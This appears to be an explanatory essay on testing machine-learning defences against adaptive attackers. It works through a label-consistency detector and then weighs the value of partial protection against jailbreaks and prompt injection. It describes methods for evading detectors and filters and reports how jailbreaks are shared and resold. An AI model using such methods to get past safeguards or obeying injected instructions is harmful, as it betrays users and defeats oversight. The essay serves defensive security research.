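# Defences tested against attackers who know how they work: what value remains and how to report it

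## What it means to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

In machine-learning security, a *defence* is any change that developers make to a system so that attacks fail more often or require more resources. The usual test is to attack the defended system with full knowledge of how the defence works, and most defences then lose much or all of their effect. Some remain partly effective, such as a detector that rejects images whose predicted labels contradict known rules. In such cases, it is unclear how much the remaining protection is worth and how to describe it.

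### Attacks on images and on language models

A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. It computes a score for each category and outputs the one with the highest score.

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although it still looks like the original to a person. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the distance D(x, x′) between the original image x and the altered image x′ be small, and that the classifier's label for x′ differ from the true one.

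The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. For images, researchers often cap the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels, which a viewer will not notice. Without a budget, the test would be pointless, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that a per-pixel cap poorly matches real-world threats. They defend it because it gives robustness a precise meaning, and because a model that fails under so tight a limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

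Two measures follow from the budget. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the system still handles correctly under attack. *Attack success rate* is usually the share of attack attempts that succeed, but sometimes it is the share of the attacker's goals achieved, so readers have to check which definition is used.

Attackers usually find adversarial examples by searching in small steps. They choose a *loss*, a number that falls as the model's output approaches the one they want. They use the model's internals to compute the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel. Then they nudge the pixels, recompute the gradient and repeat. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

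A *jailbreak* is an input that lets a user get around the restrictions a developer placed on a language model. The attacker is the user, who usually wants content that could harm the public, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A *prompt injection* is text that someone other than the user writes to turn the model against the user's wishes, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that the model reads. It works because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains. The victim is typically the user, whose files or private data the attacker wants.

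A *filter* is a separate check, often a second model, that reads the language model's input or output and blocks what looks harmful. The counterpart for images is a *detector*, which flags or rejects suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. The *false rejection rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that a filter or detector rejects.

### Knowledge of the defence and access to the model

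A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, worked with three levels of knowledge about a detector:

- **Nothing.** The attacker builds adversarial examples against the bare classifier and has no idea that a detector stands beside it. This is the *unaware attacker*.
- **The design.** The attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a *surrogate model*, an imitation of the target, and attack that instead, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.
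- **Everything.** The attacker also holds the detector's parameters.

Attackers who know how a defence works can still differ in their access to the model. With *white-box* access, they see the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients. With *black-box* access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues subdivide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's scores or only its final answer.

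One example shows that knowledge and access can vary independently. Madry and colleagues defended an image classifier by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and then attacked it in several ways. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, sorted those attacks by what each attacker had. Three of them are enough here:

| Attack | Access to the model | Knowledge of the defence |
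|---|---|---|
| Directly on the defended model | Parameters | Full |
| Through a copy trained with the same defence | Architecture and scores | Full |
| Through a copy trained on ordinary images only | Architecture and scores | None |

The attacker has the same access in both attacks through copies, but different knowledge. In the direct attack, the attacker knows the same things as in the attack through a defended copy but has different access.

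The literature often merges an attacker's knowledge with their access. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) applies "black-box" to an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, and "white-box" to one who knows its parameters. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also includes knowledge of the defence, whereas a review of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), lists knowledge and access separately. "Robust to black-box attacks" may therefore mean that the defence withstood attackers who had studied its design but could only send queries, or that it withstood attackers who did not know it existed, which is a much weaker claim.

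Athalye and colleagues describe a threat model by listing what the defender might reveal or withhold, rather than by using a label. The list covers the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness at the time of use, and query access. They think a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying unaware attackers, since stopping them is a bare minimum that predicts nothing about later attacks. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them. In the 2019 paper, they regret not having said so, because later authors cited their work in support of the weak test. Rejecting the test entirely is harsh if most of a system's real attackers are unaware, but it is sound as a rule about evidence, because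 a high score against people who were not trying to beat the detector cannot show what happens when they do try.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The practice of assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is older than computing. In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on. The second, which now bears his name, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be such "that it may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English version republished in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

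He used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. His reason for not relying on this secrecy was practical. The French army used a code dictionary at the time, and if many officers carried one, any engagement involving one of them could expose it, even if nobody was corrupt. He concluded that the ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

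Only the key remains secret, and Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents can change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe think people forget this half of the doctrine. An army can replace a stolen key much more easily than it can replace a whole system in the middle of a campaign.

Kerckhoffs also rejected an early argument for partial protection. Some authorities held that a cipher is good enough if it takes the enemy three or four hours to break, because wartime orders matter for only that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every further message in the same key, so they have to do the work only once per key.

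Machine learning researchers adopted the principle partly for Kerckhoffs's own reason. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers can only send queries. The principle also makes test results easier to interpret. If testers withhold knowledge from the attacker and the attack fails, the failure may reflect the attacker's ignorance as well as the defence's strength, and Nasr and colleagues want a test that isolates the defence's strength. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge and access will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

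Carlini and colleagues still allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it behaves like a key, meaning that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify if the attacker knows how the system draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the model's normal output.

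NIST points out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms, unlike some cryptographic methods, have no security proofs, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work. When a defence survives a test, we learn only that those testers did not break it, so how hard and how cleverly they tried is part of the result.

### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an *adaptive attack* as one that an attacker builds after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. An *adaptive attacker* is someone who attacks in this way. If the defenders change the defence after the test, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and a new one is needed. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the last evaluation of a model on test data.

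Attackers often adapt by choosing a new loss function for their search. Suppose the detector is a second network that outputs a number d, which is positive when it flags an image and negative otherwise. An unaware attacker ignores d and searches for an image that the classifier mislabels. Carlini and Wagner, who evaded all ten detectors they studied, attacked one such detector by merging the two networks into a single function. If the classifier has N categories, the merged function has N + 1. The first N keep the classifier's scores, and the extra one, "adversarial", gets the score (d + 1) · m, where m is the classifier's highest score. When m is positive, the extra category scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. An attacker can therefore fool the classifier and avoid detection in a single search, using the same algorithm as the unaware attacker, by finding an image that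 the merged function assigns to an ordinary category of their choice.

A defence that stops the strongest known attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates this with a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *n*. The known attack moves every letter back by 13. If the designer switches to 14 places, that attack produces gibberish, but the new cipher is exactly as weak as the old one because the attacker only has to move the letters back by 14. The designer could try all 26 rotations and then start on other ways of shuffling the alphabet, of which there are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶), without gaining any security.

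Kerckhoffs had made the same observation about the same family of ciphers. He wrote that one can vary them endlessly, but to the person breaking them they are all one system. The same procedure breaks them all: find the sign that stands for *e*, the most common letter in French, and work out the other letters from there. A change to the cipher matters only if it defeats this procedure, and trying a list of past attacks does not test whether it does.

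Carlini adds that defending against fixed attacks is no longer an achievement. He counted more than 200 defence papers in 2018, and well over half presented defences that already worked against attackers confined to existing algorithms. He also warns against what he calls the most common comparison in the literature, in which a new defence that stops 90% of fixed attacks appears to beat an older one that stops 10% of adaptive attacks, even though the two figures measure different things.

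Nasr and colleagues have since found the same problem in language models. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Some defences do survive adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender's answers, across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter only had to keep a few embedded secrets out of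 responses, a narrow task that may suit this kind of defence unusually well.

Many results fall between these extremes. Suppose a detector stops 95% of attacks by unaware attackers and 30% of attacks by adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner found a more extreme case on images of handwritten digits, where two detectors caught about 98% of unaware attacks but adaptive attacks succeeded every time. Those detectors can be reported as failures. The hypothetical one can't, but its report can't lead with the 95% either. The 30% alone doesn't give the *residual benefit*, which is the improvement that remains, with an adaptive attacker, over the *undefended baseline* (the same system without the defence, attacked equally hard). Some of the attacks that the detector stopped might have failed anyway, and some of the attackers it stopped might succeed at the next attempt.

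## A worked case: a detector that rejects contradictory labels

The detector in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) was less effective against an adaptive attacker but still offered some protection. It protects *multi-label* classifiers, which can give one image several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". Some labels imply or rule out others, since every cat is an animal and no animal is a vehicle. If an attacker makes the classifier label a motorbike "cat" but leaves the "vehicle" label in place, the labels contradict each other and the detector rejects the image.

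The detector needs *domain knowledge*, which here means rules about the labels that hold for every image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a related check that needs no written rules. The check runs two vision models on the same road scene and flags the image when the models disagree about which objects it contains and where those objects are.

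### From rules to a constraint loss

Melacci and colleagues introduce their method with four labels (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules. Every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and every image shows at least one of the four.

The classifier gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to 1. Melacci and colleagues check a rule by treating the scores as degrees of truth. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A and B" becomes A × B. Only a cat that is not an animal can break the rule "every cat is an animal", so the penalty for that rule is cat × (1 − animal). If an image scores 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "animal" scored 0.95, the penalty would be 0.045.

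Suppose that the same image scores 0.1 for "motorbike" and 0.8 for "vehicle", as it might if an attacker had disguised a motorbike as a cat. The four penalties are then:

| Rule | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every cat is an animal | cat × (1 − animal) | 0.72 |
| Every motorbike is a vehicle | motorbike × (1 − vehicle) | 0.02 |
| No vehicle is an animal | vehicle × animal | 0.16 |
| At least one label applies | (1 − cat) × (1 − animal) × (1 − motorbike) × (1 − vehicle) | 0.01 |

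The *constraint loss* of an image, written φ, is the weighted sum of its penalties:

φ(x) = μ₁p₁(x) + μ₂p₂(x) + … + μₙpₙ(x)

Here pₕ is the penalty for rule h and μₕ is that rule's weight. With every weight set to 1, the example image has a constraint loss of 0.91.

The attacker cannot get this image past the check by raising the "animal" score alone. If that score is a, the first and third penalties add up to 0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a, which never falls below 0.8. An image that scores high for both "cat" and "vehicle" breaks one rule if it is labelled an animal and another if it is not. The attacker must also lower the "vehicle" score, so changing one label means changing several.

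An attacker could satisfy every if-then rule by pushing all the scores to zero, because a rule about cats cannot be broken when the score for "cat" is zero. The fourth rule in the example prevents this, and Melacci and colleagues advise giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present. In their experiments, they gave a weight of 10 to the rule that requires a main label, such as the name of an animal, and a weight of 1 to the others.

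### Training and rejection

Melacci and colleagues use the constraint loss twice. During training, they minimise

supervision loss + λ × average constraint loss

where the supervision loss is the usual penalty for getting known labels wrong, and λ sets how much the rules count. They tried eight values of λ and kept the one that gave the best classification on held-out data.

The rules add information because only 30% of the training images had any labels, and in one of the three datasets the researchers also hid 90% of the labels on those images. When a photograph has no label, training cannot correct the classifier for wrongly predicting "cat", but it can still penalise the classifier for predicting "cat" without also predicting "animal".

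Once the classifier is trained, the detector computes φ for each new image and rejects the image if φ exceeds a threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues set τ so that the detector rejected 10% of the validation images, which are ordinary images held back from training. Neither step uses adversarial examples, and there is no separate detector network to train.

The method relies on the classifier's labels fitting the rules less well on unusual images than on ordinary ones. Training lowers the constraint loss only on the training images and others like them. If an attacker alters an image so that it no longer resembles these, its labels may contradict each other. If the classifier's labels fit the rules on every image, they would never contradict each other and the detector would reject nothing.

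### Three datasets and their rules

The researchers tested the method on three collections of images, each with a set of "main" labels and a set of supporting ones:

- **ANIMALS** has about 8,300 photographs and 33 labels. Seven main labels name an animal (albatross, cheetah, giraffe, ostrich, penguin, tiger or zebra), and the others name features or broader groups, such as "hair", "long neck" and "bird". Sixteen if-then rules, which come from a benchmark by the computer scientist Patrick Winston, connect them. One states that a bird that is a good flier is an albatross.
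- **CIFAR-100** has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. The main labels are 100 narrow classes, such as "otter" and "trout", and each belongs to one of 20 broader classes, such as "aquatic mammals" and "fish". The rules mostly restate this hierarchy.
- **PASCAL-Part** has about 10,100 images, with labels for 20 objects and 44 parts. Its rules list the parts that an object can have and the objects that can have a part. A handlebar, for example, implies a bicycle or a motorbike.

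In ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, each image has exactly one main label, and the rules include this fact. A developer could therefore present the system as an ordinary single-label classifier by showing users only the main label and keeping the supporting labels for the detector. Melacci and colleagues also tested this arrangement.

All the classifiers started from ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on a large general collection of images. In the *fine-tuned* version, the researchers retrained the network's last convolutional layer and trained a new output layer. In a lighter version, they trained only the output layer.

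### Attacks with and without the rules

The attack works on the classifier's raw scores, before the classifier converts them to the range from 0 to 1. It selects the true label with the lowest score, lₚ, and the false label with the highest, lₙ, because these are the easiest to flip. It then changes the image in small steps to minimise

max(lₚ, −κ) − min(lₙ, κ) + α × φ

while keeping the total change below ε. The first term pushes the true label down and the second pushes the false label up. The cap κ stops the search from wasting effort on a label that has already flipped decisively, and the attack can then move on to another pair of labels. The third term is the constraint loss, so the search also favours images whose wrong labels agree with one another.

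An attacker who knows the rules sets α above zero, so that one search targets both the classifier and the detector, as with Carlini and Wagner's merged function. In this attack, which Melacci and colleagues call white-box, the attacker also has the trained classifier.

In the black-box attack, α is zero. The attacker is unaware of the detector and uses a surrogate model with the same architecture, trained on a different sample of the data. This attacker lacks both the rules and the trained model, so the gap between the white-box and black-box results does not show how much knowing the rules alone helps an attacker.

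Melacci and colleagues trace both attacks on one photograph of an albatross, with ε = 1. In the black-box attack, the label changes to "ostrich", but the constraint loss rises above the threshold and the detector rejects the image. The loss would rise if "bird" and "good flier" kept their high scores, because the image would then break the rule about albatrosses.

The rule-aware attack also begins by flipping the label, and the constraint loss rises at first. Later steps keep the label "ostrich" and bring the loss back below the threshold, so the detector accepts the image. The alteration remains almost invisible. The rules make this easier because they infer animals from features but not the reverse, so an image labelled "ostrich" need not score high for "long legs".

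Melacci and colleagues measure the change to an image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Their budgets are therefore not comparable with the cap on each pixel described earlier. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 values, three colours for each pixel. If an attacker spreads a budget of 0.03 evenly over them, each changes by about 0.0005. A per-pixel cap of 0.031 would allow each value to change by almost sixty times as much.

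### Results

The table shows the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on the main labels, in per cent. The attacks used ε = 0.5 on ANIMALS and ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-100. The first row is the undefended baseline.

| Classifier | ANIMALS: clean | ANIMALS: rule-aware | ANIMALS: black-box | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: rule-aware | CIFAR-100: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.6 | 25.6 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
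| Rule training only | 99.1 | 31.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 39.3 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 31.1 | 55.1 |
| Both | 93.2 | 60.7 | 98.3 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 60.2 |

Melacci and colleagues counted a rejected attack image as correct and a rejected clean image as an error, so the full defence can score higher under the black-box attack than on clean images.

On ANIMALS, the full defence raises robust accuracy under the rule-aware attack from 25.6% to 60.7%. This gain of 35.1 percentage points is a first estimate of the residual benefit. In the black-box setting, accuracy rises by 47.1 points to 98.3%, but an attacker who has the rules and the model still succeeds on almost four images in ten.

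The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 98.6% to 93.2%. Rule training by itself slightly improves accuracy, so the whole loss comes from the detector, which rejects about six in every hundred images that the same classifier would have labelled correctly.

Rule training and rejection together add more than the sum of their separate gains. Under the rule-aware attack on ANIMALS, rule training alone adds 6.1 points and rejection alone adds 13.7, but together they add 35.1. This is probably because rule training cuts the average constraint loss on ordinary test images from 0.38 to 0.09. The researchers can then set a much stricter threshold and still reject only 10% of validation images, which leaves the attacker less room to break the rules.

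The lighter version gave similar results. Under the rule-aware attack, the full defence raised its accuracy from 25.0% to 56.8% on ANIMALS and from 21.9% to 31.8% on CIFAR-100.

Melacci and colleagues also tested Neural Rejection, an older detector that rejects an image when its representation inside the network is far from those of the training images. Under the rule-aware attack on ANIMALS, the fine-tuned classifier with Neural Rejection scored 37.3% and kept its clean accuracy of 98.6%. The rule-based detector without rule training scored 39.3%, but its clean accuracy was six points lower.

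With rule training, the rule-based defence clearly outperformed Neural Rejection on the fine-tuned classifier, but on the lighter version it led by only 56.8% to 55.5%. Even this comparison favours Neural Rejection, because the attack included a term for defeating the rules but none for defeating Neural Rejection's own score.

The researchers also ran standard attacks from AutoAttack, a public collection of attack programs. Some of these had full access to the classifier but did not use the rules, a combination missing from the table above. One of them, APGD-T, aims at particular wrong labels in turn. On ANIMALS, it cut the rule-trained classifier's accuracy to 18.0% without the detector, but accuracy with the detector was 97.3%, so access to the model was of little use to this attack without the rules.

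A second program, APGD-CE, accepts any wrong label and did much better. It brought the full defence down to 66.6%, close to the rule-aware attack's 60.7%. It brought the detector without rule training down to 36.8%, lower than the rule-aware attack's 39.3%, which leaves some doubt about how strong the rule-aware attack was.

Melacci and colleagues' plot of the black-box results on ANIMALS helps to explain the difference. It shows how wrong each attacked image's labels were against how badly they broke the rules. No attack produced an image with moderately wrong labels and almost no broken rules, so a modest error seems hard to achieve without a contradiction. But some of the APGD-CE images had labels that were extremely wrong and still consistent. By pushing the classifier into very confident mistakes, the attack had reached regions where the labels agreed again.

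### Pairing, and the smaller gain on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the full defence adds only 8.6 points of accuracy under the rule-aware attack. This gain is smaller than on ANIMALS partly because the undefended classifier has less accuracy to lose, but it is also smaller as a share of the accuracy lost. On ANIMALS, the attack lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy by 73.0 points, and the defence recovers 48% of that loss. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers it by 30.4 points, and the defence recovers 28%.

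Melacci and colleagues explain the smaller gain by what they call *pairing*. They compare the average constraint loss on the training images, L, with the average on a set H of points scattered around the region where those images lie:

ζ(H, L) = |φ(H) − φ(L)|

If ζ is close to zero, the labels are strongly paired. The classifier's outputs then satisfy the rules about as well on strange images as on ordinary ones, so the constraint loss cannot distinguish the two. Pairing is hard to assess before training because it depends on what the classifier learns as well as on the rules.

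When the researchers inspected the CIFAR-100 classifier, they found that successful attacks often produced both a wrong narrow class and the broader class that matched it. If an altered otter becomes a "trout", the score for "fish" may rise too, without any effort by the attacker. Many other mistakes create no contradiction between the labels. An attacker who turns an otter into a "beaver" can leave the broader class unchanged, since both are aquatic mammals.

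A second cause is the threshold. The CIFAR-100 classifier breaks the rules more often on ordinary images, so the researchers had to set a higher threshold to avoid rejecting too many of them. More attacked images then fall below it.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a similar limit for a different kind of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with training so that a hidden trigger in the input later causes a wrong answer. The study covered systems that combine a neural network with logical rules, across four reasoning tasks. The rules could block a wrong answer that contradicted them but not one that satisfied them, and the network had learned the trigger in both cases.

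PASCAL-Part has richer rules than CIFAR-100, and the detector generally worked better on it. But it worked best on classifiers that had not trained on the rules, the opposite of the pattern on the other two datasets. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts such as headlights and beaks. A classifier that often detects parts that are not there learns the wrong things from rules about parts.

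### Missing and wrong rules

Anyone who writes rules by hand will leave some out and get others wrong, so Melacci and colleagues tested both cases on ANIMALS at ε = 0.5. In the first test, they removed every rule that mentions mammals, every rule that mentions birds, or both sets. Removing both sets left only four of the sixteen if-then rules. They retrained the classifiers from scratch each time.

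Under the black-box attack, which ignored the rules, more rules gave better results, and even the smallest set was better than no detector. Adding rules did not reliably help against the rule-aware attacker, who had the same list as the defender. Accuracy under that attack changed little and showed no clear trend.

For the second test, the researchers introduced errors in three ways:

- They altered four rules, so that feathers, for example, implied a mammal.
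- They added four false rules, including one that made every flying thing a mammal.
- They loosened four conclusions, so that the features of a zebra implied "zebra or tiger".

With each faulty set of rules, the detector still improved accuracy under the black-box attack, though somewhat less than with the correct rules. Because φ adds all the penalties, the sound rules partly make up for the bad ones. Loosening the conclusions did the most damage, even though the loosened rules are still true of every real zebra. The altered rules all concerned the main labels, which the attacker was trying to change, and they now allowed some mistakes that the originals would have caught.

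The faulty rules also did more harm in training than in detection. Adding the detector to a classifier trained without these rules worked better than adding it to one trained with them. Under the rule-aware attack, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the rules were sound or faulty.

A third test varied the threshold by factors of ten in both directions. Very low thresholds rejected many clean images, and very high ones let attacks through. The value that rejects 10% of validation images was a reasonable compromise under both attacks.

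### What the researchers claim

Melacci and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the rules can bypass the detector, but needs a larger perturbation than against an undefended classifier. They accept that such an attack always succeeds if ε is large enough. On ANIMALS, the attacker needed a larger perturbation to cause the same loss of accuracy in a rule-trained classifier as in an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, this was true only for small ε.

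Sotgiu (2023), one of the co-authors, writes more bluntly in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, that this detector and two others he worked on help against adaptive attackers only when the perturbation is small, and that they "might not always be useful". He adds that these are worst-case results, and that real attackers usually do not know that the defence exists or how it behaves.

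The paper similarly argues that attackers will probably lack the rules in many practical settings. But its high black-box scores cannot support this, because the black-box attacker in its experiments never tries to work the rules out. In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) took label relationships from WordNet, a public database of English words, and used them to build attacks that passed a similar consistency check.

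In the 2022 version of the study, the researchers leave open how hard it would be for an outsider to infer the rules. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues had already raised the question in the abstract of an earlier version, *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020).

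## Whether partial protection is worth having

An attacker who worked out the rules would still often fail, but the rule-based detector also rejects some ordinary images. A developer who accepts these false rejections needs a reason to think the remaining protection is worth having.

Supporters of such detectors give four reasons:

1. Getting past the detector costs the attacker something.
2. Many real attackers do not adapt to the defence.
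3. The detector adds to other layers of protection.
4. It gives the defender time to notice an attack and respond.

Any one of these could justify a detector if it held strongly enough, and a poor detector may satisfy none of them.

### What researchers disagree about

Published views on partial defences differ less than they seem to, because some concern testing and others concern deployment. Carlini and colleagues write that an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". This criticism concerns evidence and leaves open how much a properly tested defence is worth. They also accept that a project's purpose should shape its tests. Stopping outsiders from fooling one particular spam detector requires a very different evaluation from finding the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system.

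In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been through some kind of adaptive test. They do not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit, and they accept that some versions may improve robustness. But against most of the 13, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. The only remaining argument for such a defence is that many attackers do not adapt.

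Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 defences for language models, still call detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) see value even in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind regard most security improvements in machine learning as partial, meaning that attackers need much more effort and resources to reach the worst case but can still reach it.

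None of these researchers thinks a defence must be perfect to be useful, but they disagree about how much an imperfect one is worth. Its value depends largely on how attackers behave.

### The cost of getting past a defence

Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attack will succeed with enough resources. On this view, a defence can only increase the resources an attack needs, and attackers will choose the method that achieves their goal with the fewest.

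In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of the subject, so much of the effort was skilled human time, which a query count leaves out.

Laboratory results can also make evasion look easier than it is. Some studies report fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services, and the published figures are partly due to common experimental mistakes.

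Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence works rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not be trusted the way people trust cryptography.

The main objection to partial protection, which Kerckhoffs raised about ciphers, is that an attacker has to do the work of breaking a defence only once. A jailbreak is text, so copying it takes no effort. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Shi and colleagues worry most about an attack that someone can build with few resources and then use on many people at once.

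Some sellers charge for access to jailbreaks that can be reused. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals. Researchers found in August 2026 that its seller was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, another company's model, so customers don't have to find a jailbreak themselves.

Attacks on images are harder to reuse in this way. In the attack on the rule-based detector, the attacker runs a new search for each photograph, but can reuse the search program and, after obtaining them, the rules. Each additional photograph therefore takes more computing but no further human effort.

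The best reply to the objection is that shared attacks stop working. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They closely read about 3,200 of the nearly 98,000 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026. Forum members had early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods for the mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week.

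Many of them switched to jailbreaks for open models. Those jailbreaks keep working because the developer cannot update copies that people have downloaded. How long an attack stays reusable therefore depends partly on whether the defender can change the defence and how quickly they do it.

Attackers can also get around a model's refusal by switching to a less protected model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a service that its sellers market as a replacement for jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. A filter on one model can make an attacker's task harder only up to the point where using a substitute is easier. The substitute may be worse, as Hughes and colleagues found that the open models were slower and of much lower quality. Substitutes matter less for prompt injection, because an attacker who wants the contents of one person's mailbox has to get past whatever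 protects that person's assistant.

### How many real attackers adapt

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

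This evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. If a page fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently rated it harmless, and the page would never have reached the experts. An incident database also misses attacks that nobody noticed. The study shows that simple attacks are common and that some of them work, but it cannot show that sophisticated attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this in their slides, where they conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

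Attackers can also adapt without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. A gradient would make the same search more efficient. Someone who rewords a jailbreak after each refusal is doing much the same by hand, perhaps without knowing what kind of filter is blocking them.

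More recent evidence covers language models. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for well-known phrases, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions, had a language model judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand.

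Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or instructions for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

A search that begins with familiar phrases will mostly find unsophisticated attacks, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual ones. The archive also leaves out most social media. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to cut costs.

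Weak safeguards seem to matter against people who make little effort. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much useful information language models gave on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Without advanced jailbreaks, the models gave limited help, and their safeguards significantly affected how much they gave.

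Hughes and colleagues similarly concluded from the forums that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners, even where individual safeguards are fairly easy to get around, but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". They studied forums that anyone can join, so their findings provide little evidence about closed groups or organised crime.

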